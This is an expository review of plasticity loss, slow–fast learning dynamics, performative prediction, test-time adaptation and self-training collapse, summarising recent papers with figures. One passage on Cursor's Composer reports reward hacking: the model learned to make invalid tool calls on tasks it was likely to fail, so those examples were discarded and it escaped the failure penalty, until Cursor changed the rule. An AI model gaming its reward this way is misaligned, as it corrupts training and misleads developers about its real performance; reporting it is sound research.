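Most experiments on plasticity change the task abruptly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) instead blended each task into the next. For images with random labels, for example, they faded out the old labels until every label was equally likely, then faded in the new ones. In two kinds of image task and two kinds of text task, gradual change greatly reduced the loss of plasticity.

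They explain this by treating learning as the fast process and the world as the slow one. If the task changes slowly, its best parameters also move slowly, and gradient descent can keep θ in the same basin of attraction. A sudden change may leave θ outside that basin, much as behaviour can fail to track fast learning in rate-induced tipping.

Liu and Mou prove that gradient descent finds the new minimum if each step of the change is small enough and θ starts close enough to the old minimum. The proof assumes that each step only stretches or rotates the loss landscape, so the new minimum is exactly as good as the old one. This assumption fits blended images better than random labels, where nothing guarantees that the minimum stays good as it moves. The proof supports the claim that a learner can follow slow drift, but not that the solution will remain useful.

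### Regions that trap gradient descent

In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) ask why further training does not repair a network that has lost plasticity. They describe regions of parameter space in which the gradient always points along the region, so gradient descent never leaves. Such a trap can form in two ways:

- **Frozen units.** If a unit's response curve is flat at every input it receives, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect on the output. Their gradient is zero, so they stop changing.
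- **Cloned units.** If two units have the same activity and receive the same error signals, they also receive the same updates and stay identical. A layer made up of 50 identical pairs can compute only what a layer of 50 units could.

Joudaki and colleagues argue that ordinary successful training leads networks towards these regions. As a network learns a task, it represents the data with fewer distinct features, which helps it generalise but makes its units more alike.

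The traps are easier to escape in practice than the theorem may suggest. The theorem assumes that frozen units stay frozen, but new data or changes in earlier layers might revive them. Many of the traps are also unstable. In small networks, a single update with noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start an escape. Vision transformers, a larger kind of image network, also escaped but did not move far.

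*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) attributes loss of plasticity to the loss surface becoming flat in most directions. This would slow learning, because gradient descent corrects an error along a given direction at a rate of ε times the curvature in that direction.

Researchers disagree about some remedies for plasticity loss. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation, which keeps the inputs to each unit within a standard range, made the loss worse, while Joudaki and colleagues found that it helped prevent frozen and cloned units. Both groups agree that adding some randomness can restore a network's ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues kept networks plastic with continual backpropagation, which gives a few little-used units new random weights at each step.

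### When the averaged equation predicts a recovery that does not happen

Finite training usually produces nearly identical units rather than exact clones. If a new task rewards units that differ, the averaged learning equation predicts that they will separate. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on random samples can fail to separate them.

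Their network has two rectified linear units. The first task pulls the units' weight vectors towards the same direction, while the second favors opposite directions. If the angle between the vectors is δ, only a fraction δ/π of inputs activate exactly one unit. Only these rare inputs push the vectors apart, while the rest pull them together on average. Training must therefore encounter one of these rare inputs before the angle becomes so small that they almost never occur.

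In one of their runs, the first task lasts 400 units of learning time, the step size ε is 0.001, and each update uses 16 samples. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, shrinks the angle at a rate of 0.05, so an angle that starts at about 1 radian ends near e^(−20), or 2 × 10^(−9). According to their formula, the expected number of useful inputs in all later training is only about 0.0002. The averaged equation predicts recovery after about 34,000 updates, but all four simulated runs stayed stuck.

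This result is consistent with the theory of averaging, because for any fixed length of the first task, the prediction is correct if ε is small enough. But the required ε shrinks exponentially as that task gets longer, so this guarantee is of little practical use after very long training. The proof covers only about 1% of random starting weights in a network of two units, so it shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common.

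### Learning at two speeds

One response to drift is to have parts of the learner update at different speeds, so that a fast part follows changes while a slow part retains what stays the same. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models with a method called Fast-Slow Training (FST). The slow part is the model's weights, which are updated by reinforcement learning. The fast part is a set of four or eight written prompts. Every six weight updates, a separate language model, gpt-5.2, revises the prompts based on examples of the trained model's work.

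Tiwari and colleagues compared FST with reinforcement learning (RL) of the weights alone. FST matched RL's best accuracy with 3 times fewer steps on predicting the output of code and on checking facts, and with 1.4 times fewer on mathematics. Even counting the extra answers needed to test prompts, FST generated 51% fewer answers on the first two tasks and 16% fewer on mathematics. But each step took longer, about twice as long on the code task before the researchers began reusing answers.

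At equal accuracy, FST also kept the model up to 70% closer to its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, a distance between the outputs of two models. This is partly expected, since the prompts provide some of the improvement that RL has to make by changing the weights.

Models trained with FST were also better at learning new tasks. A model first trained on mathematics with RL alone fell to almost 0% on fact checking and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step test. A model first trained with FST learned fact checking about as well as the original model could. When the researchers switched tasks every 200 steps, RL raised accuracy on the second task only from 18.5% to 21.1%, while FST reached 39.8%.

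These comparisons give FST several advantages at once: a second speed, written feedback, and help from another model. Further experiments separate some of them.

| Change | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise one prompt first, then train with RL | 41.5% on code | RL 41.4%, FST 43.7% |
| Do the same with as much prompt optimisation as FST uses | 18.5% on fact checking | 18.7% with less optimisation, FST 22.9% |
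| Revise prompts every 48 steps instead of every 6 | 39.9% on code, 20.4% on fact checking | 42.8% and 22.9% |
| Add a penalty to RL for moving away from the original model (task switching) | 20.2% on code | RL 20.4%, FST 40.6% |
| Optimise one prompt at each task switch, then freeze it | 34.2% on code | RL 20.4%, FST 40.6% |

The first two rows show that the benefit depends on revising the prompts as the weights change. A good prompt prepared in advance is not enough, even with a large budget. The penalty in the fourth row had no useful effect, so smaller weight changes alone do not explain why FST adapts better to new tasks. The last row shows that most of the gain after a task switch comes from getting a new prompt for the new task.

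The experiment in the third row comes closest to testing the effect of speed. Tiwari and colleagues say accuracy depends only weakly on how often the prompts change. But RL alone scored about 39.7% and 19.7% on these tasks in similar runs, so revising the prompts every 48 steps loses most of FST's advantage. Even this test does not isolate speed, because less frequent revision also means less prompt optimisation overall. None of the experiments compares fast and slow parts that differ only in speed.

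*Nested Learning* (2025) treats a neural network as an integrated system of optimisation problems, in which different parts update at different frequencies. The slow–fast approximation would then have to hold between each part and the next. With four parts, each updating a hundred times less often than the one before, the slowest would update a million times less often than the fastest and would have little chance to adapt unless the world changed very slowly.

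### Drift that the learner causes

The world can also change because of the learner. If a navigation app predicts a traffic jam on one road, drivers may avoid the road and the jam may never form. Performative prediction is the study of models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. Such a model is performatively stable if it best predicts the data that result from its own use.

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) considers several learners that predict the same outcome, such as investment funds predicting a price. The outcome moves against their combined predictions, and L is their total influence on it. If every learner raises a weight by 0.1, the correct weight falls by 0.1L.

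In their worked example, each learner has two weights that add up to 1. All the learners start with the same weights and learn at the same rate, so a single number θ, the first weight, describes them all. Writing ε for the learning rate, the update is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) / (θ(t) + (1 − θ(t)) e^(α(θ(t) − 0.7))), with α = 20ε(1 + L)

The stable prediction is θ = 0.7, whatever the learning rate. Differentiating the update shows that each round multiplies a small error by 1 − 0.21α. With L = 14, α is 300ε. At ε = 0.01, the multiplier is 0.37, so errors shrink steadily. At ε = 0.02, it is −0.26, so θ overshoots but still settles. At about ε = 0.032, the multiplier reaches −1 and small errors stop shrinking.

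Piliouras and Yu found chaos in their simulations at ε = 0.05. Starting from 0.20, θ goes to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96, and never settles. The learners keep overreacting to changes they caused.

For a given influence, learning provably converges if the learning rates are small enough, under some technical conditions. For any fixed learning rate, it provably becomes chaotic if the influence is large enough. In the worked example, the learning rate ε and the influence L matter only through the product ε(1 + L), so raising the learning rate has the same effect as adding influence. Adding learners can therefore make a stable learning rate unstable. If each learner has an influence of 1, then 14 learners are stable up to a rate of about 0.032, but 100 learners only up to 0.0047.

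In this model, the world responds fully within one round. Real populations often respond gradually, as the users in Prytula's recommender model do. To illustrate the difference, let x be the population's reaction, and suppose that it covers a fraction κ of the remaining distance to its full value, −Lθ, in each round:

x(t+1) = x(t) + κ(−Lθ(t) − x(t))

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ε(r + x(t+1) − θ(t))

Here r is the value that θ would have to match if nobody reacted. The eigenvalues of these equations show that learning is stable when

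ε < (4 − 2κ)/(2 + κ(L − 1))

With L = 14, the limit is 0.13 if the population reacts at once (κ = 1) and 1.15 if it covers a tenth of the distance each round. A gradual reaction makes this learner more stable, because only a small part of the reaction happens between updates. But it also makes the consequences harder to see, since a company that tried a new model for one round would observe only a tenth of its eventual effect.

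### Models that learn from their users within hours

Some companies already update deployed models several times a day. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science, a publisher of machine-learning courses, dates their account to March 2026. The cycle for Tab, mentioned earlier, is 1.5 to 2 hours.

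In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current Composer, turns their reactions into rewards, and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no serious decline. Because the cycle is short, the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour, which avoids most of the problems of training on old data.

In live-user trials comparing versions of Composer 1.5, the updates increased the share of edits that users kept by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. These trials compare groups of users at the same time, so they can miss a gradual change in how all users work. At one release every five hours, Composer could change more than 30 times a week. If programmers take weeks to adapt to a tool, Composer may be learning from people who are still reacting to earlier versions.

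Frequent updates can also reinforce a flaw in the rewards before anyone notices it. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. The model began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty for failing. Its behaviour thus determined which failures it learned from. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

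Jackson and colleagues say that most users now respond to a suggested edit within an hour, but the researchers expect longer tasks to bring feedback only every few hours or less often. If feedback took ten hours and updates still came every five hours, each update would respond to behaviour from two versions earlier. By the earlier formula for delayed updates, an update could safely correct at most about 62% of the error, compared with 100% at a lag of one version.

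## Test-time adaptation and test-time training

Cursor's models learn from users' reactions, but many deployed models get none. A traffic camera that classifies vehicles, for example, receives images without labels, and the images change with the weather and the time of day. Engineers use test-time adaptation for such models. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, class it as the branch of test-time learning that aims to keep models accurate when inputs differ from the training data. Without labels, the model often has to produce its own, and it can then train on its mistakes.

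### The pseudo-label loop

Many methods use two copies of the model, a teacher and a student:

1. The teacher labels a new batch of inputs. Researchers call these guesses pseudo-labels.
2. The student trains on the batch as if the pseudo-labels were correct.
3. The teacher moves a small step towards the student, θ ← (1 − α)θ + αθ′, where θ is the teacher's weights, θ′ is the student's, and α is the update rate.
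4. The updated teacher labels the next batch.

The teacher is a moving average of past students. Its current weights produce the labels that shape its next weights, so the loop is closed even though the inputs come from outside. The update rate α, often 0.001, corresponds to ε. Labelling takes one pass through the network, so behaviour settles before every update and the separation holds well. If learning goes wrong, the cause is probably the learning equation rather than the reduction.

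In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) define collapse as a failure in which some categories keep occurring among a model's inputs but the probability that it predicts any of them goes to zero. They argue that the only remedy for collapse is to restore the original weights.

### A classifier with two clusters

To study collapse mathematically, Hoang and colleagues built a small classifier. Its inputs are single numbers drawn from two bell-shaped clusters, labelled 0 and 1, with means μ₀ and μ₁. A share p₀ of the inputs comes from cluster 0 and a share p₁ from cluster 1. The parameters θ are the classifier's estimates of each cluster's mean and variance, and they start at the correct values.

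The classifier gives each input the more likely label. It then updates its estimate m₀ of the centre of cluster 0:

m₀ ← (1 − α)m₀ + α × (mean of the inputs just labelled 0)

The estimate for cluster 1 changes in the same way. To imitate a difficult stream, the researchers change some correct labels from 1 to 0. Let q be the fraction of inputs labelled 0 that belong to cluster 1. These mislabelled inputs pull m₀ towards μ₁. The classifier labels a share p₀/(1 − q) of all inputs as 0. This share reaches 1, and the classifier collapses, exactly when q reaches p₁.

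Let D be the distance between the true centres and d the distance from m₀, on average, to μ₁. The main theorem is

d(t) − d(t−1) ≤ αp₀(D − d(t−1)/(1 − q(t)))

The right-hand side is negative, and m₀ moves towards the wrong cluster, whenever q(t) > 1 − d(t−1)/D. This condition is easier to read in terms of s = 1 − d/D, the fraction of the way that m₀ has already moved. While m₀ lies between the two centres, the theorem holds with equality and becomes

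s(t) − s(t−1) = αp₀(q(t) − s(t−1))/(1 − q(t))

So s follows q. If q stays at 0.1, m₀ moves a tenth of the way and stops. Collapse requires q to stay above s until it reaches p₁. The theorem takes q as given, so it does not prove that the loop will raise q that high.

Hoang and colleagues simulated this with α set to 0.05, flipping 10% of the correct 1s at each step. As m₀ moved towards cluster 1, the classifier mistook more of that cluster for cluster 0, which moved m₀ further. The classifier ended up with one broad cluster covering all the data. Without the flipped labels, the same classifier stayed accurate.

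Suppose, to illustrate this feedback, that both clusters are equally common and q = 0.1 + ks, where k measures how much the error rate rises as m₀ moves. If k = 0.5, s settles at 0.2 and the classifier does not collapse. If k = 0.9, q stays above s and the classifier collapses after 8/α updates, which is 160 updates at α = 0.05, 8,000 at 0.001 and 80,000 at 0.0001. The critical value of k is 0.8 for every positive α, so the update rate affects when the classifier collapses but not whether it does.

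### Environments that come back

Earlier tests usually showed a model each environment only once. Hoang and colleagues repeated the whole sequence 20 times, much as the same lighting conditions recur each day for a fixed camera. The images had 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, and images of the same category tended to arrive together. The table gives the error rate of RoTTA, a method designed for such streams, on two standard collections of corrupted images.

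| Visit | CIFAR-10-C (10 categories) | ImageNet-C (1,000 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6% | 68.3% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 42.8% | 75.4% |
| 7 | 46.2% | 82.7% |
| 20 | 70.3% | 99.6% |
| Model without adaptation | 43.5% | 82.0% |

On ImageNet-C, the error fell for the first three visits and then rose. On both collections, it exceeded the unadapted model's error at the seventh visit. A test that ended after three visits to ImageNet-C would have shown only improvement, although the method later misclassified almost every image.

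The repetition itself does not seem to be the cause. Shuffling the order of the corruptions on each visit made no important difference. RoTTA also failed completely on CCC, a stream of millions of images whose corruptions keep changing without a fixed cycle.

On CIFAR-10-C, the collapsed model classified almost every animal as a deer and almost every vehicle as an aeroplane. Categories that were similar under the original model were the most likely to merge. This fits the two-cluster analysis, in which close centres make collapse easier.

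### Averaged and fixed teachers

In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (September 2026), Sójka, Masana and colleagues reported that slowing the teacher to limit the errors it absorbs only postpones collapse. They compared the usual averaged teacher, with α = 0.001, to a teacher whose weights never change. The student keeps learning in both cases.

The first experiment tested two training signals with all other safeguards removed. One trains the student to agree with the teacher's labels. The other, a contrastive signal, makes the features of two altered versions of the same image more similar and those of different images less similar. The table shows accuracy.

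| Training signal | Teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Agreement | Averaged | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Agreement | Fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive | Averaged | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrastive | Fixed | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

One pass hardly distinguishes the two teachers. Over 20 passes, the averaged teacher ruins the student trained by agreement.

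With a teacher ten times slower (α = 0.0001), the existing method CoTTA did better than the fixed teacher across 20 passes through ImageNet-C but fell well below it across 100.

After n updates, the original weights' share of an averaged teacher is (1 − α)ⁿ. One pass of 75,000 images in batches of 64 gives about 1,170 updates. With α = 0.001, the share is about 31% after one pass and 3% after three. Accuracy in the first experiment was already falling by then. With α = 0.0001, the share is about 10% after 20 passes and less than one part in 100,000 after 100.

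This is the difference between a small ε and ε = 0. A slow enough teacher is almost as good as a fixed one on a stream of fixed length, because it barely changes, but on an endless stream any positive ε eventually lets the student's errors into the labels. At ε = 0, the labels don't depend on what the student has learned, so the loop is open. In the illustration with k = 0.9, a fixed labeller keeps q at 0.1, so a student that learns from it moves a tenth of the way and stops, however long the stream.

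The result mostly holds for complete methods. Sójka and colleagues tested four methods on five long streams with two batch sizes. With averaged teachers, accuracy fell at least one percentage point below the unadapted model's in 21 of the 40 cases. With fixed teachers, this happened in three cases, all with the smaller batch size.

A fixed teacher does not protect a student that learns too fast. With the learning rate raised fiftyfold, RoTTA with a fixed teacher reached only 2.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C. A fixed teacher can also make a good student less accurate. Over 20 passes through ImageNet-C, CoTTA's accuracy was 35.4% with a fixed teacher, compared with 52.8% for ordinary CoTTA. Sójka and colleagues suspect that ordinary CoTTA would eventually collapse too, because it misclassified more and more of the images that the original model had classified correctly.

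Some of the fixed teacher's advantage does not come from learning. A model with fixed weights that only recalculates its normalisation statistics for each batch scored 31.4% over the 20 passes. The student trained by agreement scored 31.3%, so it apparently gained nothing from its weight updates. The contrastive student scored 36.9%, which is better evidence that a student can learn safely under a fixed teacher.

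Hoang and colleagues' method, PeTTA, lowers α as the model's internal features drift from the original ones. In effect, ε approaches zero where the loop becomes dangerous. PeTTA's error stayed near 23% on CIFAR-10-C and 60% on ImageNet-C for most of the 20 visits. The method needs statistics from data like the original training data, and Hoang and colleagues do not claim that it eliminates the build-up of errors.

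The two groups disagree about PeTTA on CCC. Hoang and colleagues report an average accuracy of about 36% on 5.1 million images, whereas Sójka and colleagues used 7.5 million and report 13.4%, which is worse than no adaptation. Length alone cannot explain the gap, because 36% of the shorter stream is 1.8 million correct answers and 13.4% of the longer one is only 1.0 million. The settings or the versions of the stream probably differed.

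### Models that train on their own text

In test-time adaptation, the model labels inputs that come from outside it. A language model that learns from its own output generates the inputs as well as the labels. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, October 2026) studies this loop.

Test-time training updates part of a model's weights on the sequence it is processing, so that the weights retain information from text that has left the attention window. These weights change slowly compared with the model's activity, so they belong to θ, even though researchers call them "fast". The text still in the window is part of x.

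Most of the experiments use a model labelled 125M. This model has an attention window of 8,192 tokens and takes one gradient step after every 1,024-token chunk. The window therefore holds eight chunks, each processed with slightly different weights.

Each stream is about 128,000 tokens long. It starts with about 8,000 tokens from a real book, and then the model writes 105 chunks of its own. At intervals, the researchers test how well the model predicts passages from later in the same book, then restore its state from before the test so that the test does not affect the stream.

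Each model is run in two versions. In the closed loop, the model keeps the update from every chunk it writes. In the control, the model reads the text it writes but discards the updates. The harm is the rise in the closed loop's loss on real text between the first and last tests, minus the rise in the control's loss.

| Model | Added loss in nats | Factor by which the correct token's probability falls |
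|---|---|---|
| 125M | 3.01 | 20 |
| 760M | 6.00 | 400 |
| 3B | 0.40 | 1.5 |

The third column is the exponential of the second and describes a typical (geometric mean) token. The failure appears at all three model sizes, but the figures do not show how it depends on size because the models also differ in their training. The closed loop and the control were nearly the same early in the stream, so a short test would have missed the problem here too.

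### Where the damage comes from

In the Fixed Generation control, the counterpart of a fixed teacher, a frozen copy of the model writes every chunk and a separate copy learns from it. The learner still trains on synthetic text and updates after every chunk, but its updates do not affect the text it learns from next. The control reduced the added loss by 98.3%, to 0.052 nats, for the 125M model and by 98.8%, to 0.073 nats, for the 760M model. Luo and colleagues did not report this control for the 3B model.

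The distance the parameters moved did not predict the damage. In separate runs with eight books, the researchers measured how far θ ended from its starting value, as a fraction of its original size.

| What the 125M model learned from | Distance moved | Final loss on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Real text before the stream only (control) | 0.0050 | 3.68 |
| Its own text | 0.0086 | 6.51 |
| Text from a frozen copy | 0.0139 | 3.75 |
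| Real text throughout | 0.0176 | 3.32 |

The model whose weights changed most predicted best, while the closed-loop run performed by far the worst after its weights changed by less than 1%. Monitoring only the size of the weight changes would have flagged the wrong runs. A small ε, measured as distance moved in parameter space, does not guarantee that learning is harmless.

By the end, 99% of the closed loop's four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 2% in the control. Such text could raise the loss by filling the attention window or by changing the weights. To separate these effects, Luo and colleagues recorded a degraded stream and played it to 125M models that had adapted to other books, a test they call Recorded Replay. Reading the recording without updates added 1.61 nats of loss. Reading it and keeping the updates added 3.87, so the updates account for another 2.27. In the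 slow–fast terms used here, the 1.61 nats come from x and the additional 2.27 from changes to θ. With the 3B model, the updates added 0.19 nats.

### The effect of a single update

These comparisons measure the combined effect of many updates. To isolate the effect of one, the researchers copied the 125M model just before a generated chunk, then kept the update in one copy and discarded it in the other.

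| Earlier updates on generated text | Effect on loss for the chunk just learned | Effect on loss for the next real passage |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | −0.137 | +0.0045 |
| Kept, with text from a frozen copy | −0.145 | +0.0018 |
| Kept, with the model's own text | −0.035 | +0.038 |

In all three cases, the update improved prediction of its own source and slightly worsened prediction of real text. The worsening stayed small except in the closed loop, where it grew from 0.006 nats at the first chunk to 0.113 at the 97th. If all 105 updates had worsened prediction as much as the first and their effects had added up, the total would have been about 0.65 nats, far less than the 3.01 observed.

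The average increase in loss grew because of a minority of streams. In another replay test, keeping updates from eight late chunks increased loss by a median of 0.006 nats but a mean of 0.75. Every increase above 0.5 nats came from four of the 24 recorded streams.

Fitting the source too closely can cause problems even without a loop. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) uses a linear approximation to analyse models that update on a few correctly labelled examples in a prompt. Along a direction in which the examples have strength λ, T steps of size ρ correct a share 1 − (1 − ρλ)ᵀ of the error. The best share is λ/(λ + λ*), where λ* is the ratio of noise to signal. If λ* equals λ and ρλ = 0.1, the model should correct half the error, which takes six or seven steps, and further steps mainly fit noise. If λ* is a tenth as large, the best number of steps is about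 23, so no fixed number suits both prompts.

### Real text between the model's own chunks

Luo and colleagues also replaced some of the generated chunks with real ones, and the models kept the updates from both kinds. This test used different books, so the harm without replacement is 1.19 nats instead of 3.01.

| Real chunks out of 105 | Arrangement | Longest run of the model's own chunks | Added loss in nats |
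|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 105 | 1.19 |
| 5 | Even | 17 | 1.03 |
| 33 | Grouped | 12 | 0.72 |
| 11 | Even | 8 | 0.44 |
| 21 | Even | 4 | 0.08 |
| 33 | Even | 3 | 0.07 |

The harm depends on the length of the longest run of the model's own text rather than on the amount of real text. Eleven evenly spaced chunks of real text worked better than 33 chunks in groups. This may be because a run of more than eight chunks fills the whole attention window with the model's own text, but the experiment did not test this.

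### Learning rates and the missing threshold

To check whether the failure was limited to models built for test-time training, the researchers applied Adam, an ordinary optimiser, to an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, at two learning rates.

| Learning rate | Harm from its own text (95% interval) | Benefit from real text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.026 (−0.071 to 0.122) | 0.139 |
| 0.0001 | 1.231 (0.580 to 2.350) | 0.168 |

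The higher rate clearly does harm in the closed loop, while the experiment detected no harm from the lower rate. These results don't show whether there is a threshold between the two rates or the harm grows smoothly with the rate. The lower rate might also fail on a longer stream, as the slower averaged teacher did.

In a finer test on the 125M model, Luo and colleagues multiplied every update by a constant between 1/16 and 2, and the closed loop did harm at every setting. Updates a sixteenth of the normal size still added 0.39 nats, about a third of the 1.19 added at full size. These smaller updates also kept less than half of the benefit from real text.

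The researchers also did not carry out a bifurcation analysis, which would map the system's long-run states at different learning rates. The study therefore does not show whether the loop passes through a bifurcation of behaviour, of learning or of the two together. Harm was concentrated in a few streams, which could reflect either a system with two attractors or errors that grow at very different speeds.

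The averaged learning equation is little help here. Suppose that a model samples each token from its full distribution π_θ and takes a tiny step to make that token more likely. The average update is

Σ π_θ(v) ∇log π_θ(v) = ∇ Σ π_θ(v) = ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all tokens v. On average, the model should not change at all. In the main experiments, however, it sampled only from the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability. The average update then makes this favoured group more likely still.

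Removing the restriction reduced the harm from 3.01 to 1.45 nats, but the harm was still rising quickly at the end of the stream. The calculation assumes infinitely small steps, no limit on the size of the gradient and a fixed context, and a real stream meets none of these conditions.

### Remedies and their costs

Switching off learning at test time can make a model's predictions worse. On 11 streams of real text, keeping the updates lowered the 125M model's loss by 0.034 nats. In the eight-book comparison, learning from real text throughout lowered it by 0.35.

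Resets limit how long an error can last. Restoring the 125M model's original fast weights every eight chunks left 0.17 nats of harm but preserved just 44% of the benefit from real text. Resetting every 32 chunks left 1.92 nats of harm. In Hoang and colleagues' image experiments, a method that reset itself after every 1,000 images never collapsed, but its error on CIFAR-10-C stayed near 32%, compared with about 23% for PeTTA.

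A penalty on repeated tokens reduced the harm to 0.88 nats, but it does not address the cause or identify which updates are worth keeping.

Luo and colleagues propose a check called Settlement. Before an update becomes permanent, the model predicts a passage of independent real text with and without it, and keeps the update only if the loss does not rise. With this check, the gaps were 0.07 nats at 125M and −0.02 nats at 760M, neither clearly different from zero. On generated text, Settlement accepted only 22 of 936 updates at 125M and 18 of 312 at 760M, so it nearly stopped the model from learning in those streams. On a stream of real text, it accepted 89 of 113 updates, and the model did slightly better than one that kept every update.

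The check requires trustworthy real text and extra computation. It must also test the updates in sequence. In one experiment, all 113 updates passed when tested separately against the same starting weights, but applying them together raised the loss by about 1.1 nats.

If reliable labels show which text the model wrote, discarding the updates from that text is simpler than settlement and works slightly better. Settlement had a clear advantage once about 39% of the labels were wrong. Such labels don't help an agent that learns only from its own actions, because all its updates come from the same source.

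The researchers also tested such agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop. An agent with no updates fully met the request in 16.0% of tasks. The closed loop lowered this to 10.5%, even though it raised the average score, which gives credit for partly suitable purchases. Settlement, which checked the task reward instead of text, reached 18.5%. The validation and final tasks came from the same pool and may have overlapped.

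In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands, the closed loop was less predictable. At each of two update sizes, two of three runs completed none of the 134 unfamiliar tasks. The agent completed an average of 87% of them without updates and 90% to 91% with Settlement. Three runs are too few to establish that Settlement is better than not learning. Settlement also required many extra task attempts, because the current agent and the candidate each had to attempt 20 validation tasks after every 25 ordinary ones.

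## How to tell whether the separation holds in a running system

Engineers rarely have the equations of a running system, so they have to measure and experiment to find out whether learning is slow enough. Four tests can help, but each misses some kinds of failure.

### Estimating the ratio

The easiest test refines the earlier rough estimate of ε. The refined estimate is the measured change in behaviour per step, as a fraction of the distance to the edge of its basin, multiplied by the number of steps the behaviour takes to settle.

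Suppose each update moves settled behaviour by 0.2% of the distance to the edge of its basin, and updates arrive every 50 steps. Behaviour then moves by 0.00004 of that distance per step. If behaviour takes 200 steps to settle, ε is about 0.008 and the separation holds well. If a task takes 100,000 steps to settle, ε is about 4, so learning could move behaviour about four times the distance to the edge before it settles. Whether the separation holds therefore depends on the task as well as on the agent and its learning rate.

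The second figure assumes that all 2,000 updates push in the same direction. If their directions were random, the changes would add up to only about 0.002 × √2,000, or 0.09, so an engineer should also measure the total change over a long stretch of updates.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, measures change per update by comparing consecutive versions on the same requests and counting how often the outcome differs, for example when one version answers and the next refuses. This count misses changes in the content of an answer. It also doesn't measure the distance to the edge of a basin, which is the hardest part of the estimate.

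To measure that distance, a tester can freeze a copy, disturb its behaviour by increasing amounts, and note the smallest disturbance from which it does not return. In an agent with thousands of state variables, the tester can try only a few directions. The nearest edge may lie in an untested direction, so the measured distance is probably too long and the estimate of ε too low. Similarly, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that a single run can reveal another attractor, but ruling out others requires knowledge of the whole state space.

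The distance also changes as the agent learns. In model A, the learner that could cycle between two habits, suppose θ falls from −0.288 to −0.38, just short of the fold at −0.385. The distance from the upper habit to the edge of its basin shrinks from 0.48 to 0.11, settling takes about five times as long, and the same change in θ moves the habit about five times as far. Together, these changes raise the estimate about a hundredfold, although learning has not sped up.

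### Freezing the parameters

The freeze test compares the running system with a copy that has stopped learning:

1. Copy the agent and its environment in their current state.
2. Stop learning in the copy and let the original continue.
3. Give both the same inputs and the same small disturbances.
4. Compare them for several settling times, then repeat with a new copy.

Nobody can copy a chatbot's users, but a company can assign them at random to the frozen version or the live one.

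If the separation holds, the two systems behave alike at first and diverge only as fast as θ changes. If one settles while the other oscillates, learning is shaping behaviour from moment to moment, as in model C and in freezable chaos.

Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues (2025), in *Staying Alive*, simulate a slow–fast system that shows the normal drift. Their slow variable is a property of a physical plant, not a learned parameter, but the equations have the same form:

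dx/dt = 1 + u − θx

dθ/dt = 0.01(x − θ)

The input u falls slowly. A copy with θ frozen at its starting value of 1 predicts x ≈ 0.26 at time 75, when the true value is about 0.33. A copy frozen at time 50 predicts about 0.29, so replacing the frozen copy every 25 units reduces the error at time 75 from about 0.07 to about 0.04. A frozen copy remains useful for the longest replacement interval that keeps the error acceptable.

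The test can miss an upcoming failure. In model A, the frozen copy and the live learner agree for almost the whole cycle and differ only around each jump.

Some researchers use freezing to check whether an agent's stored knowledge is still useful on later tasks. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) freezes what an agent has stored after, say, 30 tasks, and tests the stored entries on the next 10. It removes one entry at a time to find out which ones do harm. This does not test the separation, because no copy of the agent keeps learning for comparison.

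### Changing the speed of learning

If the reduced learning equation is accurate, halving the learning rate and training for twice as long should produce the same course of learning at half the speed. One can test this by running the system at several rates, ending each run at the same product of rate and training time, and plotting the results against that product. Small differences between the curves that shrink as the rate falls are ordinary averaging errors. A change from settling to oscillating, or a different final state, suggests that the reduction has failed at the higher rate.

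Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, varied the learning rate in small networks that grok, which means they memorise their training examples and only much later start to generalise. On a task of translating commands into actions, lowering the rate by a factor of 100 mostly slowed learning, with generalisation taking about 68 times as many updates. On a task with nested brackets, the highest rate changed the pattern of learning, and accuracy swung up and down instead of rising cleanly.

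These networks learned from fixed data, and each pass through the network finished before the weights changed. The swings therefore probably came from weight updates that were too large, not from learning that was too fast relative to behaviour. The performative predictors described earlier also became chaotic at high learning rates, even though the world responded fully within each round. So a qualitative change in the dynamics, such as the start of swings or chaos, is not enough to identify the cause.

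A second way to slow learning is to keep each update the same size but wait longer between updates, so that behaviour has time to settle. This can distinguish the two explanations. If the oscillation stops, the updates were coming before behaviour had settled. If it continues, the updates are too large.

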